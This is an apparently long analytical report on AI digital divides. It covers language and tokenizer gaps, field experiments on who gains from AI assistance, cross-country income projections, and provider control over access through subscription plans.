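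Japan's AI usage share rose by 34%, to about 22%, between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes this partly to better AI performance in Japanese. On a common exam-style test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English in 2023. By August 2024, GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder test a year later, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other.

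The timing only partly fits, because much of the improvement came before 2025, when Japan's usage share was still less than half of Spain's despite similar incomes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also a smaller advance in language than Microsoft's account suggests. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that GPT-5's reasoning version was only marginally better in Japanese and Korean than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, and that its standard version was slightly worse than o3 in all 13 languages tested. People who had been using the weaker GPT-4o for free would still have noticed a real improvement, and news of it may have taken months to spread.

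Microsoft also mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products as possible causes. Russia, Belarus and El Salvador were among the fifteen fastest-growing countries too, and chatbots had long worked well in Russian and Spanish. Laos fits the language explanation better, because Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) named it as a country held back by its language and it was also among the fifteen, although it started from a low level.

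Better Japanese probably increased use, since few people keep using a chatbot that misunderstands them, but these data can't show by how much. A stronger test would compare use across countries before and after the release of a model that improved much more in some languages than in others. If better language skills increase use, it should rise most where the model improved most in the local language, and people there should start writing to the model in that language.

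### What a developer can change

Language also limited what people could usefully do on the early internet. Daepp and Slaughter recount Mark Warschauer's (2003) finding that people in Egypt were held back by a lack of content in their main language. An Egyptian with a fast connection and good computer skills still had to wait for someone to publish pages in Arabic, one subject at a time. A chatbot can answer in Arabic about subjects that nobody has covered in Arabic, and when its developer improves its Arabic, everyone who uses it in Arabic benefits at once.

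Token counts show how quickly this can happen. *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that text in Shan, a language of Myanmar, could take as many as 15 times the tokens of the same text in English. OpenAI has since replaced the tokenizer it used for GPT-4, and *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared the old and new ones on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

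| Language | Premium with GPT-4's tokenizer | Premium with GPT-5's tokenizer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 76% |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 72% |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 32% |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 32% |

Tamil and Amharic started with almost the same premium, but Tamil's is now about a third of Amharic's. Câmara, whose company builds competing language models, concludes that the languages furthest behind have stayed furthest behind, which is true of Amharic but not of Tamil. The Indian languages gained far more than the African ones, possibly because they have more text online and more potential customers.

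Developers also have to choose which languages to favor, because a tokenizer can hold only a limited number of entries. Serval's French tokenizer needed 13% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French news, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German. However, giving a language even a modest share of the sample text can greatly reduce its premium. In a separate experiment with only French and English, raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17.

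Egyptians who wanted more Arabic on the web could write it themselves, but Amharic speakers cannot change GPT-5's tokenizer. They have more control over open-weight models. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes a way to add tokens to a finished model, so that characters it used to split take a single token each. In tests on 12 languages with a small Llama model, the version of a text with fewer tokens often produced internal results similar to those of the original.

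## Who gains when they use AI

The third-level divide is a gap in what people end up with after using AI, such as a better job, a higher mark or a failed business. A person can have an AI subscription, know how to use it and have a model that works well in her language, and still be no better off.

Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper (2015) made the term popular with a survey of Dutch internet users. Earlier studies had mostly recorded what people did online, such as how often they looked at job advertisements. Van Deursen and Helsper asked what had happened to people offline as a result, in work and money, education, social life, politics and dealings with public institutions. People of higher social status got more out of the internet in several of these areas, even though they did not use it more extensively than others.

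Researchers can give AI to randomly chosen people and compare them with everyone else, which tests its effects more directly than a survey can.

### How small gaps multiply

A group's average gain from AI is the product of four numbers:

average gain per person = (share who use AI) × (effective use per user) × (value of that use) × (part the user keeps)

Effective use includes only the occasions when AI helps, so it depends on skill as well as time spent. The user's share of the benefit is below 100% if an employer or customer gets some of it.

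In this hypothetical example, group B is 20% behind group A on every factor. The last column shows what happens if AI is worth more to people in group B because they are novices.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B as novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks helped per user each month | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Value per task | $10 | $8 | $20 |
| Part the user keeps | 60% | 48% | 48% |
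| Average gain per person | $60 | $25 | $61 |

Group B gains 59% less than group A, although no single gap is larger than 20%. Novices can make up for this only if each task is worth about twice as much to them as to group A. AI can also lead people to make worse decisions, in which case those who use it more lose more.

Most experiments measure only the value of use. They leave out who would have used AI anyway and who would have kept the proceeds.

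### Experiments in which weaker workers gained more

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant used an early GPT model from OpenAI, now several generations old. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

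Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. They found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant's suggestions. During outages, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its advice closely.

In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested a similar tool, built on its own Qwen models, that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Alibaba randomly gave the tool to about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents, and *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. Agents with access identified problems 8.2% faster, and customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with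 the same problem within three days. The average gains were modest partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

At Alibaba, agents with low ratings before the test improved the most, but among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, and top agents who used the tool spent longer away from each customer before replying. The gap between agents therefore narrowed partly because the best agents' service got worse.

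Both studies compared people who already had the same job, so employers had screened out many of the differences between them. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. In late 2025, the participants had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. It raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group, which reduced the gap from 0.55 to 0.14.

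The researchers then took the assistant away and asked more questions about the same problem. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had retained something, but they scored 0.20 below the more educated AI users. People who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better on these questions only if they had also put in sustained effort themselves.

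In this experiment, the less educated group gained about 1.5 times as much from AI (1.24 divided by 0.83). In the European Union, people with high education are 2.2 times as likely to use AI as people with low education. If the Argentine ratio applied there and other factors were equal, the highly educated would still gain about 1.5 times as much per person, averaged over users and non-users. This is a rough illustration, because test scores are not money and the two studies define education differently, but it shows how AI can narrow gaps among its users while widening them in the whole population.

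In older experiments, AI also helped weaker workers more. Cruces and colleagues describe a trial with 758 management consultants in which AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. The consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, on tasks it could do well.

### Experiments in which stronger people gained more

The best-known evidence that AI can widen gaps comes from Kenya. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls and car washes, between May and November 2023. Half were given WhatsApp access to a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The others received an online training guide. Four in five had never used generative AI.

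On average, the AI adviser had no clear effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were in the bottom half before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those in the top half did about 15% better. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger than the evidence that the top half gained. The journal article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited".

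The researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review that struggling and more successful business owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but followed different suggestions. Struggling owners tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. More successful owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

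The World Bank's trial in Nigeria is harder to classify. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school programme in nine public schools in Benin City. In mid-2024, pupils of about 15 practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, starting from prepared prompts, while teachers walked around and kept them on task.

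After six weeks, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than pupils who had not. The gain was 0.24 in English alone and 0.21 on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material. Pupils at every level benefited, but those with better marks or from better-off homes gained more. De Simone and colleagues heard that for many of the poorest pupils, this was one of their first times using a computer.

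The programme may therefore have narrowed the gap with pupils in richer countries while widening the gaps among these pupils. Girls were an exception because they started behind the boys and gained more, although this result depends partly on one girls' school.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Pupils who lost the lottery received no extra lessons, so the estimate combines the effects of the chatbot and up to 18 hours of additional supervised English. Only 64% of lottery winners and 50% of losers took the final test, which could bias the result in either direction. The estimate also falls to 0.16 without the largest school. The researchers project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but this is much less certain than the six-week result because it assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate.

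Studies of programmers disagree on whether AI helps novices or experienced developers more. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with less experience gained more from an AI coding assistant, and a study of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The larger study was not an experiment, so experienced developers may have differed in when and why they chose to use AI.

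### Why the results differ

| Setting | Model | What the AI supplied | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software support | Early GPT model | Replies to customers | Less skilled agents |
| Alibaba support | Qwen, early 2024 | Diagnoses and solutions | Lower-rated agents |
| Business task in Argentina | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Help with analysis and writing | Less educated adults |
| Small businesses in Kenya | GPT-4, 2023 | Open-ended advice | Owners already doing well |
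| English lessons in Nigeria | GPT-4, 2024 | Tutoring | Pupils with better marks or richer families |

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, propose that AI widens gaps when users have to check its output themselves and narrows them when someone else has done the checking. They argue that the effect depends on the "judgement burden", the expertise people need to separate good AI output from bad. A support agent has to judge one short reply about a familiar kind of problem. A struggling shopkeeper has to decide which of a dozen plausible ideas suits her street and her customers, and she may be struggling because she lacks the expertise to make such decisions well.

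The results for consultants fit this explanation. AI helped the weaker consultants most on tasks it could do well, but consultants who used it on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

Dang and Nguyen also studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides before students received them. Only the macroeconomics half of the course had these materials, and only in 2024/25. The researchers compared the change in macroeconomics marks from the previous year with the change in microeconomics marks. By this measure, the materials added 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of the gain went to the weakest fifth of students.

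If a fifth of the class received three quarters of the gain, those students must have gained nearly nine marks each, which is surprisingly large for podcasts and quizzes. Some of that gain may reflect a few unusually low marks the year before, since the average gain became less certain when the researchers removed them. The evidence is stronger that the share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell by about 25 percentage points. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the study can't show whether the tutor's checking made the difference or whether weaker students simply benefited from having more to revise with.

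The results from Nigeria do not fully fit the theory either. Stronger pupils gained more even though teachers supervised the sessions and pupils were given ready-made prompts. Their familiarity with computers may have mattered more than their judgement, and pupils with better marks also attended more sessions. In the formula, both familiarity and attendance would appear as more effective use.

People also differ in whether they can act on what AI tells them. A support agent can send a suggested reply with one click, while a business owner may need money, staff or reliable electricity. Otis and colleagues attribute the losses among struggling business owners in Kenya to poor judgement, but they did not randomly assign which advice the owners followed. A struggling owner may have cut prices because that required no money up front, while renting out gaming accessories meant buying them first.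 Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because struggling owners also spent more on advertising. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving some owners a cash grant along with the AI.

The more of a task AI does, the less the user's ability matters. In Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good answers regardless of how much effort they put in. Newer models can do far more without help, so they will probably narrow the differences between users on self-contained tasks like this one. Running a business is different because the owner has to decide which problems to work on and carry out the solutions.

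Better models could still change the result in Kenya. The 2023 adviser had little information about each business, and Otis and colleagues suggest giving AI an owner's accounts and details of her competitors so that it can filter out generic advice. A current model with access to a shop's sales records could check whether a price cut would lose money before recommending it, so the owner would need less judgement of her own. A trial of such a system would show whether the losses among struggling owners came from the limits of the early adviser or from problems that better advice can't solve.

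### When pupils learn more

Pupils who produce good work with AI have not necessarily gained, because they are supposed to be able to do it themselves afterwards. The largest recent review of AI in schools, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, covers 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. According to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), these came from a collection of 1,686 papers, so about 97% of the research could not show whether AI helped. Only five of the newly added studies of pupils took place in American schools.

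The review found that pupils generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* had also found that AI often improved pupils' work while they were using it, but the gain could shrink or disappear when they worked without it.

In a trial with 839 high-school students in Turkey, those who could use GPT-4 freely did better on mathematics practice problems than students without it, but worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. A version designed to help students learn rather than give them answers largely avoided this harm.

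But restrictions do not always help. In another trial covered by *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access had no clear effect. Five weeks of AI feedback on homework also had no detectable effect on Chinese physics students' exam results.

The economist David Deming has become more optimistic after reading 75 studies, mostly randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or no effects and 10 with negative effects. Journals may be more likely to publish positive results, so he separately counted the 14 studies whose researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. This is reassuring, but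 with only 14 studies the true proportion could plausibly be between about 40% and 85%.

His count is at least more varied than other researchers' published summaries. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. All of them found that AI helped learning, but the audit found serious flaws in the research that peer reviewers had missed.

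Deming also mentions a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini designed for teaching. Students who used it made very large gains in mathematics compared with students who had ordinary lessons. Like the Nigerian trial, it suggests that AI tutoring can help in countries where human tutors are scarce. But a large average gain doesn't show which students benefited most, and Dang and Nguyen point out that most experiments on AI in education report only averages.

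Deming's explanation of when AI helps implies that the benefits will be uneven. He advises students to think for themselves first and then use AI as a tutor or critic, but believes that only some have the self-control to do this without guidance. Pupils whose parents or teachers can guide them should therefore gain more. However, good schooling does not protect students from the temptation to let AI think for them. At Brown University, students averaged 96% on a take-home exam in a course that supposedly banned AI, then 49% on the final exam, which the professor held in person.

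### Who keeps the gain?

Even when AI makes a worker more productive, the benefit may go to her employer or its customers. Suppose a support agent earns $20 an hour and resolves two problems an hour, so each one costs her employer $10 in wages. If AI helps her resolve 30% more and her hourly pay stays the same, that cost falls to about $7.70, and her employer keeps the difference, minus the cost of the AI. If she earns $10 for each problem instead, her pay rises to $26 an hour. If competitors adopt the same tool and cut their prices, most of the saving may eventually reach customers.

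The customer-support studies contain little evidence on how firms divide the gain in practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on changes in wages, but they found that customers became more polite, fewer asked to speak to a manager and fewer new agents quit, so the agents probably had better working days. At Alibaba, customers had to write less and were slightly more satisfied, but their chats, which averaged nearly eight minutes, were only about six seconds shorter.

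*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 Danish study of eleven occupations in which workers reported that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers keep that gain if they can go home an hour earlier, but not if they have to fill the hour with more work for the same pay. Leaving early is more often possible in professional jobs than in call centres, so the time savings may favour people who are already well placed.

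The Kenyan owners had no employer to share with, so they kept their gains and bore their losses themselves. But when struggling owners cut their prices, part of what they lost went to their customers, some of whom may have been just as poor.

Levelling can also weaken workers' bargaining position. If a newcomer with AI does as well after two months as others do after six, employers have less reason to pay for experience. They might hire more novices, which would help people with few qualifications, or they might automate the job altogether. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ask whether companies should pay workers for the data used to train AI systems. The best agents gained the least from the assistant, though their chats helped train it.

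## From unequal use to unequal national income

The third-level divide between countries depends on how well people use AI, and also on the jobs they do, the firms they work for and what those firms sell abroad. If offices produce 5% of a country's output, AI that doubled every office worker's productivity would raise national income by only about 5%. A country can also lose income because of AI that nobody there uses, for example if American companies replace call centres in Manila with software.

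### Earlier technologies

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) studied 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, across about 150 countries. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. They also estimated the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country eventually uses in proportion to its income, compared with Western countries.

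They inferred both from the curve of each technology's use over time. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. The height of the curve, after allowing for income, gives the intensity. The table shows averages for six of the technologies, with intensity converted into a percentage of the Western level.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Average intensity |
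|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 119 years | 98% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 74 years | 84% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 48 years | 56% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 32% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 13 years | 47% |
| Internet | 1983 | 7 years | 38% |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, but fastest outside the West. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached a typical Western country after 39 years and other countries after 88. That 49-year difference fell to less than four years for a technology invented in 1983. But the gap in intensity of use grew. Some of that growth may reflect differences in country coverage, since the data cover only 31 countries for spindles and 58 for the internet.

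A formula from their model shows how each gap affects income in the long run:

income ratio = e^(*g* × *L*) × (1/*a*)^1.5

The income ratio is Western income per person divided by income per person elsewhere, and *g* is annual economic growth. *L* is the number of extra years that other countries wait for new technologies, and *a* is their intensity of use, with the Western level set to 1. Before the Industrial Revolution, when growth was about 0.2% a year, a 49-year wait made the West only about 10% richer than other countries. At modern growth of 2%, the same wait would make the West 2.7 times as rich, and a four-year wait would make it only 8% richer. But if a country used every technology at 38% of Western intensity, the West would be about four times as rich as that country.

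This fits the published paper, in which Comin and Mestieri (2018) attribute much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century to lags and in the twentieth to intensity. In their simulation, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world grew 3.2-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality, so they say that technology accounts for about 80% of the divergence. But they assume that technology drives income, while bad roads or weak government could hold back both. The simulation also ends in 2000, before mobile phones and the internet had spread through most poor countries, so their intensity gaps may have narrowed since.

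Comin and Mestieri suspect that intensity of use diverged because people learn to use technology productively through practice. Countries that industrialised early built up knowledge that made the next technology easier to absorb. Van Dijk describes a similar feedback among individuals.

The shift from lags to intensity resembles the shift from the first- to the second-level divide, but differs because a country's intensity combines how many people use a technology with how much each of them uses it. If only a third of people are online, intensity is low, but the problem for the other two thirds is still access.

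With AI, the lag between countries in first adopting the technology has almost disappeared. Microsoft's Copilot had users in 227 countries and territories by 2024. If the historical pattern holds, the income gap between countries will depend on how much they use AI and what they use it for.

### Use and exposure by national income

The World Bank publication *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber 2026) compares visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user in May 2025. Internet users in high-income countries averaged nearly 50 times as many visits as those in low-income countries, 8 times as many as those in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as those in upper-middle-income countries.

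These differences are far larger than those in Microsoft's data, which suggest that internet users in the least connected countries are about as likely to use AI as internet users elsewhere. Microsoft counts users and the World Bank counts visits, so both could be partly right if AI users in poor countries use it less often. But the fiftyfold difference in visits probably overstates the gap in overall AI use. Counts of website visits can miss people who use ChatGPT's phone app or another company's chatbot, and Microsoft's method can overstate use in the least connected countries.

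A third estimate comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) finds that ChatGPT has about ten times as many users per person in high-income countries as in low-income ones. The gap in internet access is much smaller, so it explains only part of the difference.

People's jobs also limit how much they can use AI. Economists call a job "exposed" if AI can do or assist with many of its tasks. A bookkeeper's job is highly exposed and a farm labourer's is not. On one common measure, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

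Mahler and colleagues think these figures understate the gap. AI can't help a bookkeeper who has no computer, and their index assumes that people in each occupation do the same tasks as Americans. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), which adjusts for the tasks people do in 108 countries, finds much lower exposure in low-income countries, mostly because tasks differ within the same occupation. For example, a shop manager who keeps accounts in a paper ledger has less use for AI than one who uses a spreadsheet.

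Exposure is also a poor guide to who uses AI now. In middle-income countries, IT workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of AI use, while managers use it relatively little despite their high exposure.

### Firms, exports and scarce experts

A worker can start using a chatbot in minutes, but her employer may have to reorganise before output rises. An insurer that wants AI to process claims first needs digital records, staff who can check the results, and money for the change. Chaar and colleagues note that firms in poorer countries tend to be smaller and find it harder to borrow. Only 32% of firms in low-income countries have a website, about half the share in high-income countries. The same AI may therefore add less to output in poorer countries, even where individual workers use it well.

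For countries that sell office work abroad, AI's effect on national income depends on whether it assists workers or replaces them. Suppose an American company can get a customer's problem solved for $15 at home or $4 in the Philippines. If AI makes agents in both countries 15% more productive, the costs fall to about $13 and $3.50, and the Philippines keeps its advantage. If software can solve the problem alone for $1, the company no longer saves money by sending the work to the Philippines.

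In *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025) presents the United Nations Development Programme's case that AI may widen inequality between countries. He counts call centres among the most exposed workplaces and warns that Viet Nam and the Philippines could lose jobs and lack the public money to cushion the loss. According to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, the World Trade Organization expects wages to rise overall but service workers in developing countries to face the greatest disruption.

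Chaar and colleagues are more hopeful about exporters. They point out that India and the Philippines use more AI relative to the size of their economies than rich countries do, possibly because so many of their workers provide IT and business services. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if AI use rises less than proportionally with income, as Anthropic found for Claude, poorer countries will usually have more use per dollar of GDP. At Anthropic's elasticity of 0.7, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use about twice as much AI per dollar of GDP.

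Countries may gain most where AI supplies expertise they lack. A medical chatbot might save patients a trip in a city with many clinics, but in a district without a doctor it could give many people their first medical advice. In *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber see this as a way to ease shortages in medicine and schooling. Little of the benefit would show up in GDP at first, because free advice has no price, but healthier and better-educated people could earn more later.

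### What the projections assume

The most detailed projection comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from an assumed rise in productivity in a benchmark country and scale it for every other region:

productivity gain = (*P* × *E*) / (*P*₀ × *E*₀) × *A* × benchmark gain

Here *P* is a region's preparedness for AI, measured by an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and *E* is the exposure of its jobs to AI. *P*₀ and *E*₀ are the benchmark country's values. *A* is access to AI technology, which equals 1 if nothing restricts it.

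In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as schools, shops and hospitals, the United States has a preparedness of 0.77 and an exposure of 0.67, while low-income countries have 0.35 and 0.47. The formula gives low-income countries about a third of the American productivity gain. A model of the world economy then adds investment, trade and price changes, which narrows the gap, so that low-income countries' GDP gain is about half the American one. The table shows the results after ten years under high and low assumptions about the benchmark gain.

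| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, high | GDP gain, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia and Russia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

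The benchmark gain determines how much everyone benefits but hardly affects the ratios between regions. Those ratios depend on preparedness and exposure, so the finding that better-prepared countries gain more follows from the model's assumptions. When Cerutti and colleagues halve access for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, those countries' GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising preparedness in poorer countries to the level of their best-prepared peers narrows the gap but does not close it.

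Even the high projection implies only a small divergence. If American GDP rises by 5.4% over ten years and that of low-income countries by 2.7%, the ratio between them grows by less than 3%. The historical divergence was far larger, though it also took much longer.

The model also treats exposure as purely beneficial. It leaves out unemployment, so a call centre that AI could replace counts in a country's favour. The UNDP argument treats the same exposure partly as a danger. Schellekens describes a "capability gap", because richer countries can adopt AI sooner, and a "vulnerability gap", because poorer ones have less protection when it displaces workers. The two gaps don't necessarily affect the same countries. A mainly agricultural country may gain little from AI and lose few jobs to it, while the Philippines could gain more but also lose more jobs.

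UNDP presents an argument about likely tendencies rather than a model, and its conclusion assumes that rich countries' head start will matter more than poor countries' chances to catch up. The argument is also not fully independent of the IMF's projection, because Schellekens uses the IMF's preparedness index as evidence. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements study of 56 economies, uses the index too. If the index misjudges which countries will benefit, all three could be wrong in the same way.

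One possible problem is that the index averages its components, although some are indispensable. Good regulation can't make up for a lack of electricity, and only 47% of people in low-income countries have electricity. Chaar and colleagues argue that missing electricity or literacy can prevent AI use altogether. They treat a country's productivity gain as the product of adoption, exposure and the gain per task. If low-income countries had a tenth of rich countries' adoption, half their exposure and the same gain per task, their productivity gain would be a twentieth as large, far below the IMF's estimate.

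Other assumptions can reverse the result. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, describes WTO projections for 2040 in which AI raises GDP in low-income economies by 8% if the present technology gap between countries persists. If those economies partly catch up in infrastructure, policy and productivity, the gain is 15%, more than the roughly 12% projected for high-income economies.

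The catch-up scenario also replaces much of the "advanced AI" that mainly benefits highly skilled workers with "basic AI" that helps less skilled ones, who are more numerous in poor countries. Bacchetta and colleagues acknowledge that both changes contribute to the 15% gain, so it can't be attributed to better infrastructure alone.

Estimates of the total gain vary even more than estimates of its distribution. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If that continued for ten years, the region's economy would be about 22% larger than without AI. By contrast, the IMF's high projection is a gain of 3.5% for China and 3.0% for the rest of emerging Asia.

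### The case for catching up

Poor countries sometimes skip an older technology and go straight to a newer one, which economists call leapfrogging. Cerutti and colleagues cite Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending and saving money by mobile phone. Many Kenyans had a phone but no bank nearby, so M-Pesa spread faster there than mobile payments did in rich countries, where people already had cards and bank accounts. Its success also led to better mobile networks and new technology companies.

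AI could follow a similar path. A clinic without a records system has no old software to replace, and a country doesn't need its own data centres to use a chatbot hosted abroad. Existing phones can run some useful tools. In Colombia, an app called Tumaini can diagnose banana diseases without an internet connection. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) suggests delivering AI advice through voice calls on basic phones, which would reach people who can't read or can't afford a smartphone. Poorer countries also have younger workers, and Chaar and colleagues estimate that this could raise adoption by 5–10%.

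Prices strengthen the case. According to Chaar and colleagues, in late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69% on a standard set of difficult questions at a cost of more than €900, while a cheap model scored 52% for about €20. Cheap models also improve, as Anthropic's cheapest one did in Yoruba between 2025 and 2026. Countries that can't afford the best models may therefore get similar abilities for much less a year or two later.

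In Comin and Mestieri's formula, a two-year lag costs a country only about 4% of its income if the world economy grows at 2% a year. If AI raised growth to 10%, the same lag would cost about 18%. Falling prices would therefore protect poor countries much less if growth were that fast.

Chaar and colleagues doubt that leapfrogging will happen on a large scale. In the World Bank research they cite, which covered 11 countries, firms that had barely used landlines widely adopted mobile phones, but firms without computers and the internet did not skip ahead to advanced automation, which depended on both. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) adds the example of One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied schools with computers. Many of the computers went unused or were misused because schools lacked trained teachers, suitable materials and reliable connections.

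Both sides may be right about different uses of AI. A farmer who photographs a diseased leaf needs a phone and a working app, much like an M-Pesa customer. Using AI to plan factory production requires digital records and reliable power, much as automation does. Poor countries therefore have a better chance of catching up in advice on health, schooling and farming than in company productivity.

### What the data can settle

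Data do not yet show whether AI is widening the income gap between countries, and the projections assume how much it raises productivity. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses global usage data to study the gains, which at least ties the estimates to what people do with AI.

Changes in office-service exports are easier to trace to AI than changes in GDP, so they may provide an earlier test of how AI affects national income. If Philippine call centres handle more work with fewer people, the country's income could rise while some workers lose their jobs. If the call centres export less while their foreign clients serve as many customers as before, AI has probably moved some of the centres' income abroad.

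## Access set by a few providers through prices, limits and release decisions

The IMF's projection includes a term for access to AI, which equals 1 when access is unrestricted. For frontier models, providers largely determine this term through their prices, usage limits and choice of customers, though governments can overrule them.

Researchers built the idea of a digital divide around things that households owned. A family that bought a computer in 1995 could use it as much as they liked until it broke, even if the manufacturer went bankrupt. Someone who uses frontier AI sends requests to a provider's computers, and the provider can raise the price, tighten the limits, replace the model or close the account. Households have always rented their internet connections too, but they could reach mostly the same websites through any company.

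### What a subscription buys

Anthropic, for example, offers individuals several plans with different levels of access. Its main models, from the most capable to the cheapest, are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The table combines a feature list from Anthropic's website in late November 2026 with prices from Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* and, for the Ultra plan, AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*.

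| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly limit | Opus | Fable | Priority at busy times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Not specified | No | No | No |
| Pro | $20 | 1× | Yes | Only with paid credits | No |
| Max | $100 | 5× | Yes | Up to half of the weekly limit | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 10× | Yes | Up to half of the weekly limit | Yes |

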